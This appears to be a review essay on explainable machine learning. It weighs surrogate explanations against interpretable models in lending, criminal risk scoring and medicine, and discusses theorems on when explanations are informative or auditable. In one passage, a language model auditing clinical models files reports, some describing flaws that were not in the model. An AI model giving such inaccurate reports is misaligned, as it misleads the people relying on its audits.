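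Fleisher finds that LIME shares several features with successful idealisations. Such idealisations make a complicated system simple enough to follow. They also show which factors make no important difference. The ideal gas law does this by setting the interactions between molecules to zero, and LIME does it by greying out parts of an image. Finally, they isolate one pattern from many. For instance, biologists explain why vampire bats share food using a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually. The model is unrealistic, but removing the complications makes it easier to see how sharing benefits the bats in the long run.

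Mittelstadt and colleagues also compare surrogates to scientific models but draw the opposite conclusion. Engineers can rely on Newtonian physics because they know where it breaks down. GPS satellites, for example, are accurate enough only if their designers allow for general relativity. People who receive a local surrogate seldom know its limits, and a surrogate whose limits are unknown is at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading. Mittelstadt and colleagues think surrogates can be extremely useful to experts but are of highly questionable value to the people affected by a decision.

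The two cases seem to differ mainly in whether the user knows the approximation's limits. A physicist knows that the gas law works at low pressure and high temperature, and has a more accurate equation for other conditions. A loan applicant given five weights doesn't know when they are accurate and has no better model to use when they aren't. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) offers theoretical support, proving that several common kinds of explanation are uninformative about a model's predictions unless one can assume that the model is simple or robust.

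The comparison with flagged idealisations is also doubtful for short lists. People who study gases know that molecules interact, so they don't mistake a model's zero interaction for a fact. When LIME gives a feature a weight of zero because the list is full, the reader has no reason to doubt it. In the hypothetical model with ten contributions, the six unlisted features together mattered more than any two of the listed ones. An idealisation should distort only what makes little difference or what its users knowingly set aside, and the omitted features meet neither condition.

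Sullivan takes a position between the two sides. She argues that falsehood alone doesn't make an explanation bad, but that some idealisations fail. For example, in 2021 a Dutch health institute modelled nitrogen pollution and, to save computation, assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 km. Deposits from farms spread much further in the model, which therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later removed the assumption. Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealisations too, partly because nobody has settled which distortions are acceptable for which purpose.

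Fleisher's defence is meant to show only that nothing *in principle* prevents surrogates from giving understanding, and it allows that successful uses may be rare at the moment. Fleisher also distinguishes understanding a model from giving people the reasons they are owed. If a bank tells an applicant that their income was too low, "it had better be true that this is what drove the decision". Otherwise the bank has not respected the applicant's right to an explanation.

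This concession gives Rudin much of what she wants for high-stakes decisions. Suppose a bank's software gives 95% of refused applicants the true main reason for their refusal. Its explanations would give an auditor a good picture of how the model works. But of 1,000 people refused, 50 would get a false reason, and some of them might spend a year paying off debts when the real obstacle was a short credit history. High average accuracy doesn't help those 50 people, who need to know why they were refused.

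### Validation instead of explanation in medicine

Some critics share Rudin's distrust of explanations but not her conclusion. In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods offer medicine a "false hope". In Cinà and colleagues' summary of this argument, explanations can help users study a model's general behaviour but not judge a single case, because users often can't tell whether an individual explanation is sensible and fall back on intuition.

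Their remedy, as quoted by Holm, is "thorough and rigorous validation" of the black box in as many different populations as possible, to establish that patients do better and that marginalised groups are not disproportionately affected. They compare black boxes to drugs. Randomised trials have shown that some drugs work, so doctors prescribe them without knowing how they work.

This contradicts Rudin's claim that people who can't trust the explanation can't trust the model. If a trial shows that patients live longer when doctors use a model, that is a good reason to use it, whatever the quality of its explanations. Explanations are also poor evidence of whether a model can be trusted. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, warn that an explanation can be persuasive and still provide little evidence that the prediction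 is dependable.

A trial result is an average, so a trial showing that a model is right for 95% of patients doesn't identify the 5% for whom it is wrong. A doctor who sees that a prediction relies on a mistyped glucose level can catch one of those errors. Conditions can also change after the trial. Rudin notes that a model's accuracy, unlike a drug's chemistry, can drop substantially when a hospital buys new x-ray equipment.

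Cinà and colleagues therefore reject the choice between validation and explanation. They regard thorough testing as the default for every medical model and treat the need for explanations as a separate question. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may not need explanations, while a tool that predicts complications might, if doctors are supposed to assess the reasons for its predictions. They also question the comparison with drugs, since hospitals let only trained specialists operate radiography machines because those machines can fail in ways that someone has to control. Trials are also slow, expensive and often unrepresentative of ordinary practice, so an explanation that exposes an implausible model before a trial starts can save a lot of work.

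Holm defends explanations for a different reason, which is that doctors and patients are supposed to make many decisions together. In an example Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, a black box ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. A doctor who can only tell her that the system is very accurate can't discuss why this treatment is better than the others. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some medical decisions, but not for shared ones like this.

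This patient needs to know why the operation would be better for her than another treatment, and a surrogate probably could not tell her. It might show that her age and the size of the tumour contributed most to the ranking, but her question is about her disease, not the software. Cinà and colleagues argue more generally that explanation methods do not usually provide evidence about the effects of treatments. These methods describe how a model behaves, and a doctor can learn about cause and effect from that only if the model itself is causal.

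Validation is even less of a substitute for explanation outside medicine, where some institutions owe people reasons for their decisions. Better average accuracy doesn't supply those reasons. A bank can prove that its model predicts defaults very well and still owe each refused applicant specific and accurate reasons. A court that uses a well-tested risk score still has to let defendants contest their scores.

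Even Cinà and colleagues, who defend explanations against seven criticisms, recommend using a simple transparent model whenever possible. They disagree with Rudin mainly about what to do when using one isn't possible.

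## Whether an interpretable model can replace the black box

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models necessarily predict much worse than black boxes, particularly when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. Her claim is about accuracy in predicting real outcomes, whereas fidelity is how closely a surrogate agrees with the black box it describes. An interpretable model makes the decisions itself, so fidelity does not apply to it, but it may predict outcomes less accurately than a black box would.

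A model's error in matching the black box can differ a lot from its error in predicting real outcomes. On Eshbaugh's insurance data, a surrogate with high fidelity still predicted costs worse than a linear model trained on the costs themselves. Equally accurate models can also disagree often. Two models that each classify 66% of defendants correctly could disagree on as many as 68% of them. Even an accurate interpretable model therefore can't be used to explain why a black box turned someone down, and it helps only if it replaces the black box.

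### CORELS and COMPAS

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared COMPAS with a short list of if-then rules. Their program, CORELS, searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

In the recidivism test, the penalty per rule (λ) was 0.005, so a rule had to reduce error by at least half a percentage point to be worth including.

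The data were 6,907 records from Broward County, with 13 yes-or-no features that left out race. CORELS found the best list within a second and took about a minute to prove that no other list scored better on the training data. Angelino and colleagues repeated this on ten training samples. For most of them, the whole model was this list or a very similar one:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
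2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average when tested on people held back for testing. COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs, was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. Accuracy varied by nearly 2 points between test samples, so the half-point difference is negligible. A list based only on age and prior offences did about as well.

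This is a good reason to doubt that COMPAS is worth paying for, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if it weren't secret. Better evidence about black boxes is that random forests, support vector machines and AdaBoost (another method that combines many simple models) were not significantly more accurate than CORELS either. But Angelino and colleagues ran them with default settings and gave them age only in five broad ranges, which removed detail that a flexible model might have used.

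All these methods were wrong about a third of the time. Angelino and colleagues write that data from the justice system do not yet support highly accurate predictions. Three rules can match a complex model more easily when the extra complexity does little to improve accuracy.

### When better data matter more than the algorithm

Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets, accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s, and reports from a new manhole inspection programme. When the data was held fixed, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped the team correct the data and discover false assumptions about how it had arisen, which improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found were sparse and used features the team had refined during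 the project.

This is one researcher's account of one project, and a team could then train a black box on the corrected data. But a comparison on fixed data can't measure this benefit of interpretable models, so it may understate their value.

In a study of heart attacks, the data mattered much more than the algorithm. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten kinds of model to identify which of 442,067 survey respondents had ever had a heart attack. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random person with the condition a higher score than a random person without it. All ten models initially scored about 0.89. However, two of the features, including whether someone had had a chest scan, were likely consequences of a heart diagnosis and would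 be of little use for screening. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05.

Without those two features, the ten models' scores were within 0.0045 of each other. TabICL, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, scored highest, at 0.8440. CatBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, scored 0.8439, an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) scored 0.8430, and logistic regression scored 0.8405. An EBM is an additive model that has one curve for each feature, such as risk plotted against age, and adds up the curves' heights. It can also include terms for some pairs of features. The EBM made predictions for 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

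### Benchmarks on many tables

Broader comparisons have often favoured interpretable models too. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by Hand that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off. In *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) reviewed 143 papers that compared the two and judged the additive models' loss in performance to be modest for many applications with tabular data.

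Newer black boxes have widened the gap. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selected 51 data sets from 1,053 candidates, keeping only real prediction tasks with 500 to 250,000 training rows. Its public leaderboard uses Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard as of October 2026. The table also gives the percentage by which the best method's error was lower than the listed method's, averaged across data sets.

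| Method | Elo, all 51 data sets | Best method's error lower by | Elo, 13 numerical tasks | Best method's error lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network) | 1,957 | 4% | 2,395 | 1% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,389 | 17% | 1,497 | 10% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,336 | 18% | 1,422 | 11% |
| EBM (additive model) | 1,220 | 21% | 1,105 | 17% |
| Random forest | 1,138 | 23% | 1,130 | 16% |
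| Linear model | 949 | 35% | 397 | 39% |

By these ratings, XGBoost should beat the EBM on about two data sets in three, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on nearly all of them. Elo measures only how often a method wins, so the error columns are a better measure of what a user would lose. If an EBM has an AUROC of 0.85 and the error is the distance from 1, an error 21% lower means an AUROC of about 0.88. That difference could matter a great deal in medical screening. The EBM's disadvantage is much smaller against boosted trees, at least for classification. It is larger when the task is predicting numbers, where plain linear models do very badly.

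The heart attack study used older pretrained networks, rated only about 1,250 to 1,300 on this leaderboard. The latest networks might do better on the survey data, but such close agreement among ten different methods suggests there is little room for improvement. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) likewise found that earlier pretrained networks were typically less than one percentage point more accurate than tuned boosted trees.

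The average also hides large differences between data sets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven classification tasks using macro F1, which weights all classes equally and is 1 for perfect predictions. On one task, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, replacing XGBoost would need a very good reason, because logistic regression scored 0.224 and a decision tree 0.448, compared with 0.638 for XGBoost.

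The choice of interpretable model matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 data sets. For predicting numbers, EBMs did best, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, while linear models came near the bottom. For classification, EBMs had a slight lead, but the results of most other methods, including optimal sparse decision trees, overlapped too much to rank clearly. On a yes-or-no question, a short tree may therefore do about as well as an EBM with dozens of curves, though the tree can take much longer to train.

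An organisation can also use the black box to build an interpretable replacement. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes a method that selects 5 to 30 rules from a large set of boosted trees. These rules consistently predicted better than tree-based models of the same size built by other methods. If the organisation discards the trees and uses the rules to make its decisions, the rules no longer need to match the trees faithfully.

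### The argument from many good models

Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. For many data sets, a large number of models predict almost equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, and if the set is large enough, it probably includes a simple model.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a condition under which the Rashomon set contains simple models. Every complex model must have a simple model within some distance δ of it, where distance measures how much two models differ. If several non-overlapping balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, each ball contains a simple model, so the set contains at least as many simple models as balls.

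For example, suppose a model has a single weight and counts as simple if that weight is a multiple of 0.1. Every weight is then within 0.05 of a simple one. If all weights from 0.32 to 0.61 predict almost equally well, two separate intervals of width 0.1 fit in that range, so it must contain at least two simple weights. It actually contains three (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6). If only weights from 0.32 to 0.38 predict well, no such interval fits, and the range contains no simple weight.

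*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise causes so many models to be about equally good. The case for replacing a black box with an interpretable model is therefore strongest for outcomes that are hard to predict, such as a new arrest or a loan default. It is much weaker for tasks like recognising animals in clear photographs, where the right answer is rarely in doubt.

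The distance condition is also hard to meet. If an outcome depends on a hundred features, six-feature models may all be too far from the good ones. The theorem could still guarantee a simpler model, but that model might have sixty features, too many to be readable.

Measuring the Rashomon set directly is difficult, so *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running many kinds of algorithm and seeing whether they perform similarly. They clearly do on the heart attack data, but not on the task where scores ranged from 0.224 to 0.638. Similar performance is only a sign that a simple model may exist. The sign is most convincing when one of the algorithms is itself simple, but the argument is hardly needed in that case because a simple model is already available.

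Even if a good simple model exists, finding it can be slow. Angelino and colleagues lowered λ from 0.01 to 0.0025 to allow longer lists on data on New York police stops. The best list grew from 3 rules to between 6 and 10, and the time CORELS took to find it and prove it optimal rose from 70 seconds to about 27 minutes.

Rudin acknowledges that a small change to the data or the algorithm can produce a completely different model that is just as accurate. She sees this as giving experts more freedom to choose a model they can interpret. The drawback for the people assessed is that a defendant, for example, may be high-risk under one of these models and low-risk under another, and accuracy provides no grounds for choosing between them.

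### Images, text and other raw data

A single pixel or a fraction of a second of sound means nothing to a reader, so a short list of either would not be an interpretable model. A list of weighted words is readable and may be enough to sort messages by topic, but no short list of rules can summarise a medical report.

Rudin describes a neural network for images that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training pictures. The network adds up these similarities to make its prediction, so they are part of its actual computation. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were derived from. However, a deep network still calculates the similarities, and a person can't follow why it rates two throats as similar.

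The same limit applies to a similar method for tables. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last step of pretrained networks so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes in the training data. The modified networks performed about as well as existing pretrained networks on 55 data sets. A bank could use this method to show an applicant which past borrowers counted most towards the prediction, but it could not fully explain why the network gave those borrowers the most weight.

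An interpretable model can sometimes replace a black box if people first turn the raw data into meaningful features. Rudin helped develop 2HELPS2B, a score for the risk of seizures in hospital patients. A clinician looks at a recording of the brain's electrical activity and answers six questions. Brief rhythmic discharges add two points, and five other findings, including an earlier seizure, add one each. A score of 0 means a risk below 5%, and a score of 3 means 50%. According to Rudin, the score is as accurate as black-box models, and hospitals that used it cut monitoring time per patient by 64%. A trained person has to read every recording, and doing the same for millions of photographs would be impractical.

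### Models that are interpretable only in name

A model can belong to an interpretable family and still be too large to read. The EBM for heart attacks used 37 features, so a reader would have to study 37 curves as well as the terms for pairs of features. In the apartment experiments, people struggled to predict the output of a model with only eight coefficients. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are simple enough, and notes that those with more than two classes are hard to interpret even when relatively simple. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) points out that a weighted combination of many rules may be unclear even when each rule is clear.

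The EBM's position on the leaderboard shows how well an additive model can perform when its size is not limited. A five-term model, which is short enough to read in full, may be less accurate.

Single decisions of a large model can still have short explanations. In a large decision tree, for instance, a reader only has to follow one path, and if the tree itself makes the decisions, that path is exactly what the model computed.

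A model that is simple enough to read can still use opaque features. Suppose a lender adds up three numbers, and one of them is a credit score bought from a company that keeps its formula secret. Anyone can follow the addition, but an applicant with a low credit score still doesn't know why it is low.

### Secrecy and the cost of replacement

Organisations often keep using black boxes for reasons other than accuracy. Rudin points out that there is no clear business model for selling a three-rule list that anyone can copy. Interpretable models also take more computing and expert time to build, and many organisations lack people with the training. Some organisations never try to build one. In a 2018 credit risk competition run by the company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models turned out to perform just as well, and an additive model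 won one of the prizes.

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. She concedes that applying the first rule too broadly could discourage companies from useful work.

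The first rule also needs a definition of "equally well". Bin Tareaf and colleagues decided in advance to ignore differences in AUROC of up to 0.005. How large a difference can be ignored depends on the decision, since one extra percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more correct predictions for every 100,000 people. The weaker rule avoids this problem by making the difference public so that others can judge whether it is worth the loss of transparency.

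### Where the premise holds

The evidence best supports Rudin's premise when the data are tables with meaningful columns, the prediction is yes-or-no, and the outcome is hard to predict. Parole, many credit decisions and health screening from questionnaires fit this description. In these cases, an organisation that prefers a black box should have to show that the black box predicts better, and by how much.

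For other tables, the best black boxes now clearly outperform interpretable models on average, particularly when the task is to predict a number. Training an EBM and a sparse tree alongside the black box takes little extra work and can show whether the difference matters for a given decision. Predictions from images, sound and free text usually require a model that is at least partly a black box, unless people can first code the data into features they understand.

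## What an explanation lets its reader conclude and verify

When an organisation keeps its black-box model private, the people it assesses usually see only a prediction and an explanation. They can't run the model, so they can't measure how well the explanation fits it. They may still want to use the explanation to predict the model's output in other cases, such as whether a higher income would get them a loan. Whether they can depends largely on what they already know about the model.

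### Which models an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues make this precise by counting what a reader can exclude. Suppose the reader knows that the model f belongs to some family F, such as all decision trees. After seeing the prediction for the input x, the reader is left with these candidates:

F_predict = the models in F that give the same output at x as f

After seeing the explanation as well, the reader is left with

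F_explain = the models in F_predict for which the same explanation at x is valid

An explanation can rule out a few candidate models without being useful. A decision tree's output is constant between its cuts, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. A reader who sees a gradient of zero at x can rule out only the trees with a cut exactly at x. But moving such a cut very slightly produces a tree that is still a candidate and makes the same predictions as the old one on any other inputs the reader might ask about.

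The definition therefore compares the candidate models' predictions on n randomly drawn inputs. The explanation is informative if, for large enough n, there is some chance that a model in F_predict produces a list of outputs that no model in F_explain can produce. An uninformative explanation rules out no combination of predictions that was possible before the reader saw it.

An explanation can be faithful without being informative. One that just repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but rules out none of the models the reader considers possible. An explanation can also be uninformative because the reader already knows what it shows. If all the candidate models are linear with every weight equal to 1, they have the same gradient, so showing it rules none of them out.

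### An example with one feature

Suppose a model uses one feature that ranges from 0 to 1. When the feature is 0.5, the model's output is 0.6 and its gradient is 0.4. The reader wants to know the output when the feature is 0.8.

A reader who knows that the model is linear can calculate the answer as 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. The gradient is informative because the reader couldn't work out the slope from the prediction alone.

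Now suppose the reader knows only that the model stays within 0.01 of some straight line. One candidate is

g(x) = 0.6 − 0.4 × (x − 0.5) + 0.001 × sin(800 × (x − 0.5))

The last term never changes the output by more than 0.001, but it adds 0.8 to the gradient at 0.5. So g has the right output and gradient at 0.5, and the reader would expect the output to rise from there, but it falls to about 0.48 at 0.8. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for the whole family of such slightly wavy lines.

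Limiting the slope doesn't help. The slope of g is always between −1.2 and 0.4, so g satisfies a limit of 1.3 in either direction. With that limit, the prediction at 0.5 is enough to show that the output at 0.8 is between 0.21 and 0.99. The gradient doesn't narrow this range, because the slope could change abruptly right next to 0.5.

A limit on how fast the slope changes does help. If the slope can change by at most 2 per unit of the feature, the output at 0.8 can differ from 0.72 by at most ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 0.09. The output must then be between 0.63 and 0.81, so the reader can be sure that it rises. This limit rules out g, whose slope changes at a rate of up to 640 per unit.

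### Results for four kinds of explanation

Günther and colleagues find the same pattern for several methods. A counterfactual here is any input that the model labels differently from the input being explained.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable models, even with a limit on the slope | Models with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
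| Counterfactual | Differentiable models, and trees of any depth | Models with a limit on the slope, if the reader also gets the counterfactual's score; trees of limited depth |
| SHAP values | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |

SHAP values at x depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A tree of unlimited depth can put a tiny leaf around any other input a reader asks about, give that leaf any output, and adjust the output elsewhere to restore the average, all without changing the SHAP values. This holds even for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth, although SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such models.

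A shallow tree doesn't have this freedom. Suppose a tree has a single cut on one feature, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all its outputs are between 0 and 1. At 0.2 the tree returns 0.9, and the SHAP value is 0.3. With one feature, the SHAP value is the output minus the average output, so the average must be 0.6. The reader can then work out, as they couldn't from the prediction alone, that the cut is between 0.2 and 0.67 and that every input beyond it gets an output below 0.53.

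An anchor with 95% precision allows exceptions, and in a deep tree those exceptions can lie around exactly the inputs the reader cares about. An anchor with 100% precision has no exceptions, so it is informative for trees of any depth. Such an anchor is a sufficient reason, which is hard to find for complex models. Sampling can't establish that an anchor has no exceptions. If 5,000 sampled perturbations that meet the rule contain no exception, the reader can conclude with 95% confidence only that exceptions make up less than about 0.06% of such cases.

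Counterfactuals seem more concrete. In Rudin's example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had $1,000 less debt. This describes only one hypothetical applicant, and the model could still refuse someone with $1,100 less debt. If the bank guarantees that the counterfactual is the closest input with a different label, then every closer input must lead to a refusal, which is informative even for very complex models. But the software that finds counterfactuals uses approximate searches that can't guarantee this.

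A limit on the slope can make an ordinary counterfactual useful. Suppose the bank approves applicants with a score above 0, the counterfactual's score is 0.2, and the score can change by at most 0.1 for every $1,000 of debt. Then the bank would approve the same applicant with any debt within less than $2,000 of the counterfactual's debt.

The negative results for all four methods still hold when the reader has any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as their regions don't overlap).

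### What the word "uninformative" leaves out

The definition counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty, so these results are less damaging than they may sound. Take an anchor with 95% precision and ten random people who meet its conditions. The chance that all ten get the opposite label is about 1 in 10 trillion, but that outcome is still possible, so by this definition the anchor rules out nothing. Yet a reader who trusts the precision figure has learned a lot about people who meet the conditions. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future research.

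Like Sullivan, they accept that imperfect explanations can help with debugging. They worry about high-risk decisions, where the one case a person asks about could be an exception.

The theorems show that a reader who can't rule out behaviour like g's can't safely draw conclusions from the explanation, but they don't show that trained models behave this way. The provider could supply the missing knowledge, for example by publishing a limit on the depth of its trees. It could also report each gradient with a radius r and a number δ, and guarantee that the gradient changes between any two inputs within that radius by at most δ times the distance between them. Günther and colleagues prove that such a gradient is informative even when the reader knows only that the model's gradients are continuous and bounded. In the one-feature example, a guarantee with δ = 2 and a radius just above 0.3 would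 let the reader conclude that the output at 0.8 is between 0.63 and 0.81.

An explanation that meets the definition of informative may still not be helpful, because the definition doesn't measure how much the reader can rule out, or whether a person could work that out from what they see.

### Attributions that do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a reader who uses one feature's attribution to decide between two descriptions of the model near x, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". It proves that some popular methods don't guarantee that the reader will do better than guessing.

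The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the model's output at x minus its average output over a set of reference inputs.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from a reference input to x.

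Suppose the reader follows some rule for answering "falls" or "rises" based on the attribution. Let the sensitivity be the rule's lowest chance of being right about any falling model, and the specificity its lowest chance of being right about any rising one. For any complete and linear method, and any family of models flexible enough to include simple bent lines,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss is right 50% of the time about both falling and rising models. A rule that is right at least 80% of the time about every falling model must be wrong at least 80% of the time about some rising models.

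The proof uses the fact that these attributions also depend on what the model does far from x. With one feature, the SHAP value is again the output minus the average output. Suppose two models both output 0.6 at 0.5, but one rises around that point and the other falls. Each can be changed far from 0.5 until its average output is 0.3. Both then have a SHAP value of 0.3, so no rule based on that value can distinguish the rising model from the falling one.

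The same construction works for zero, so a SHAP value of zero doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that concluded, from near-zero Shapley values, that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. That conclusion may be true, but it needs other evidence.

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they don't depend on distant inputs and don't have to add up to a particular total. A gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, but how small depends on the model. For g, the gradient gives the right direction only for increases of up to about 0.0024.

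LIME isn't complete either, since its weights don't have to add up to the difference between the output and the average. An anchored surrogate's terms do add up to the output, but its constant doesn't have to be the average, so the theorem doesn't apply to it either. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that these methods fail, but they still might.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem appears in ordinary neural networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For individual features, they then asked whether increasing the feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They found the true answers by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range.

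SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on images. The tests used a version of LIME that sampled close to the input and had no bins or sparsity budget, so the results may not apply to LIME's default settings.

### Asking the model directly

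Anyone who can query the model can answer such questions without an attribution, by changing the feature and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random changes it takes to detect that a model responds to a feature. If the output can change by at most L per unit, and the aim is to find an effect of at least ε within a distance δ, then n queries find it with a probability of

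1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and never report an effect that doesn't exist. For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a 92% chance.

The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries. If the number keeps growing at the same rate, 20 features would take about 200 million. The guarantee also requires a known limit on the model's slope. This limit wouldn't exempt SHAP from the impossibility theorem, which still holds for models that satisfy it.

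These are again worst cases, and an auditor with a specific question can do well in practice. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict stroke patients' outcomes and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as reversing the effect of an established risk factor. The language model GPT-6 Astra had access only to the models' predictions for inputs it chose, and it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script that also used only queries found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang had written it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for.

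GPT-6 Astra reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that a program could check failed a test that had been fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to pass, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. Someone who received only the written audit couldn't have told these apart. The surrogates it wrote for whole models were accurate but long, with an average R² of 0.976 and a median of 128 terms.

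### Checking explanations from a pool of decisions

Applicants usually can't send a bank thousands of queries, but they could pool the decisions and explanations they have received and check whether these are consistent. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many people this would take.

They treat an explanation as a region around the explained input together with a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there. Two quantities describe it:

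- The **local loss** is the share of people in the region for whom the simple classifier and the model give different labels.
- The **local mass** is the probability that a random person falls in the region.

The auditor sees a random sample of people, with their decisions and explanations, and has to estimate how many explanations have a local loss above some threshold, such as 10%.

Only people inside a region provide evidence about its explanation. If a region has a local mass of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 people pool their data, there is about a 90% chance that nobody else falls in it. The explanation could then be made up without contradicting any decision in the pool. A pool of about a million people would put about 100 in the region, enough to estimate a local loss of 10% to within about 6 percentage points.

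Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that combining weak evidence from many explanations doesn't avoid the problem. For any auditing method, there are a model and a set of explanations on which it fails at least a third of the time, unless the number of people is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the smallest local mass. They also describe a method that succeeds with a number of people proportional to 1/λ, apart from logarithmic factors, so the number needed depends largely on the size of the regions.

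Regions tend to be tiny when there are many features. If a region covers half the range of each of 20 independent, evenly spread features, it contains about one person in a million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which every accurate linear explanation covers a tiny region. The data lie on three closely nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation of a ball-shaped region either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. This maximum is about 1 in 20,000 for ten features and 1 in 1.2 billion for twenty.

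Narrowing the neighbourhood usually improves an explanation's fit, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence about whether the fit is real. With 20 independent features, halving the neighbourhood's width in every direction makes an audit take about a million times as much work.

Explanations with large regions are easier to check. Even where anchors were narrowest in the simulations described earlier, they covered 1% of the records on average, so about 100 people in a pool of 10,000 would fall inside such a region. But the bound depends on the smallest region, which can be much smaller than the average. SHAP values can't be audited this way, because they specify neither a region nor a classifier to compare with the decisions.

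Even a successful audit would establish only fidelity, not that the explanations name the features the model uses.

### When the reader doesn't trust the provider

Providers can give misleading explanations when it suits them, so the value of an explanation depends partly on whether the reader has reason to trust the provider. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) compares audits of honest and dishonest providers. The auditor chooses inputs, and the provider returns a label and an explanation for each. The auditor is testing whether changing one particular feature, such as gender, ever changes the label.

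Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the model labels the two inputs differently in 1% of all such pairs, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding one.

Honest explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. If the auditor knows that the model is linear, a single closest counterfactual is enough, because the change it describes is proportional to the model's weights. If the counterfactual leaves gender unchanged, the weight on gender is zero. For decision trees, the explanation is the path that led to the prediction. On three data sets, the auditor needed an average of 2 to 54 queries, depending on the tree, compared with 9 to 905 for random testing. Anchors don't help in the worst case, but typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to learn a linear model of census incomes.

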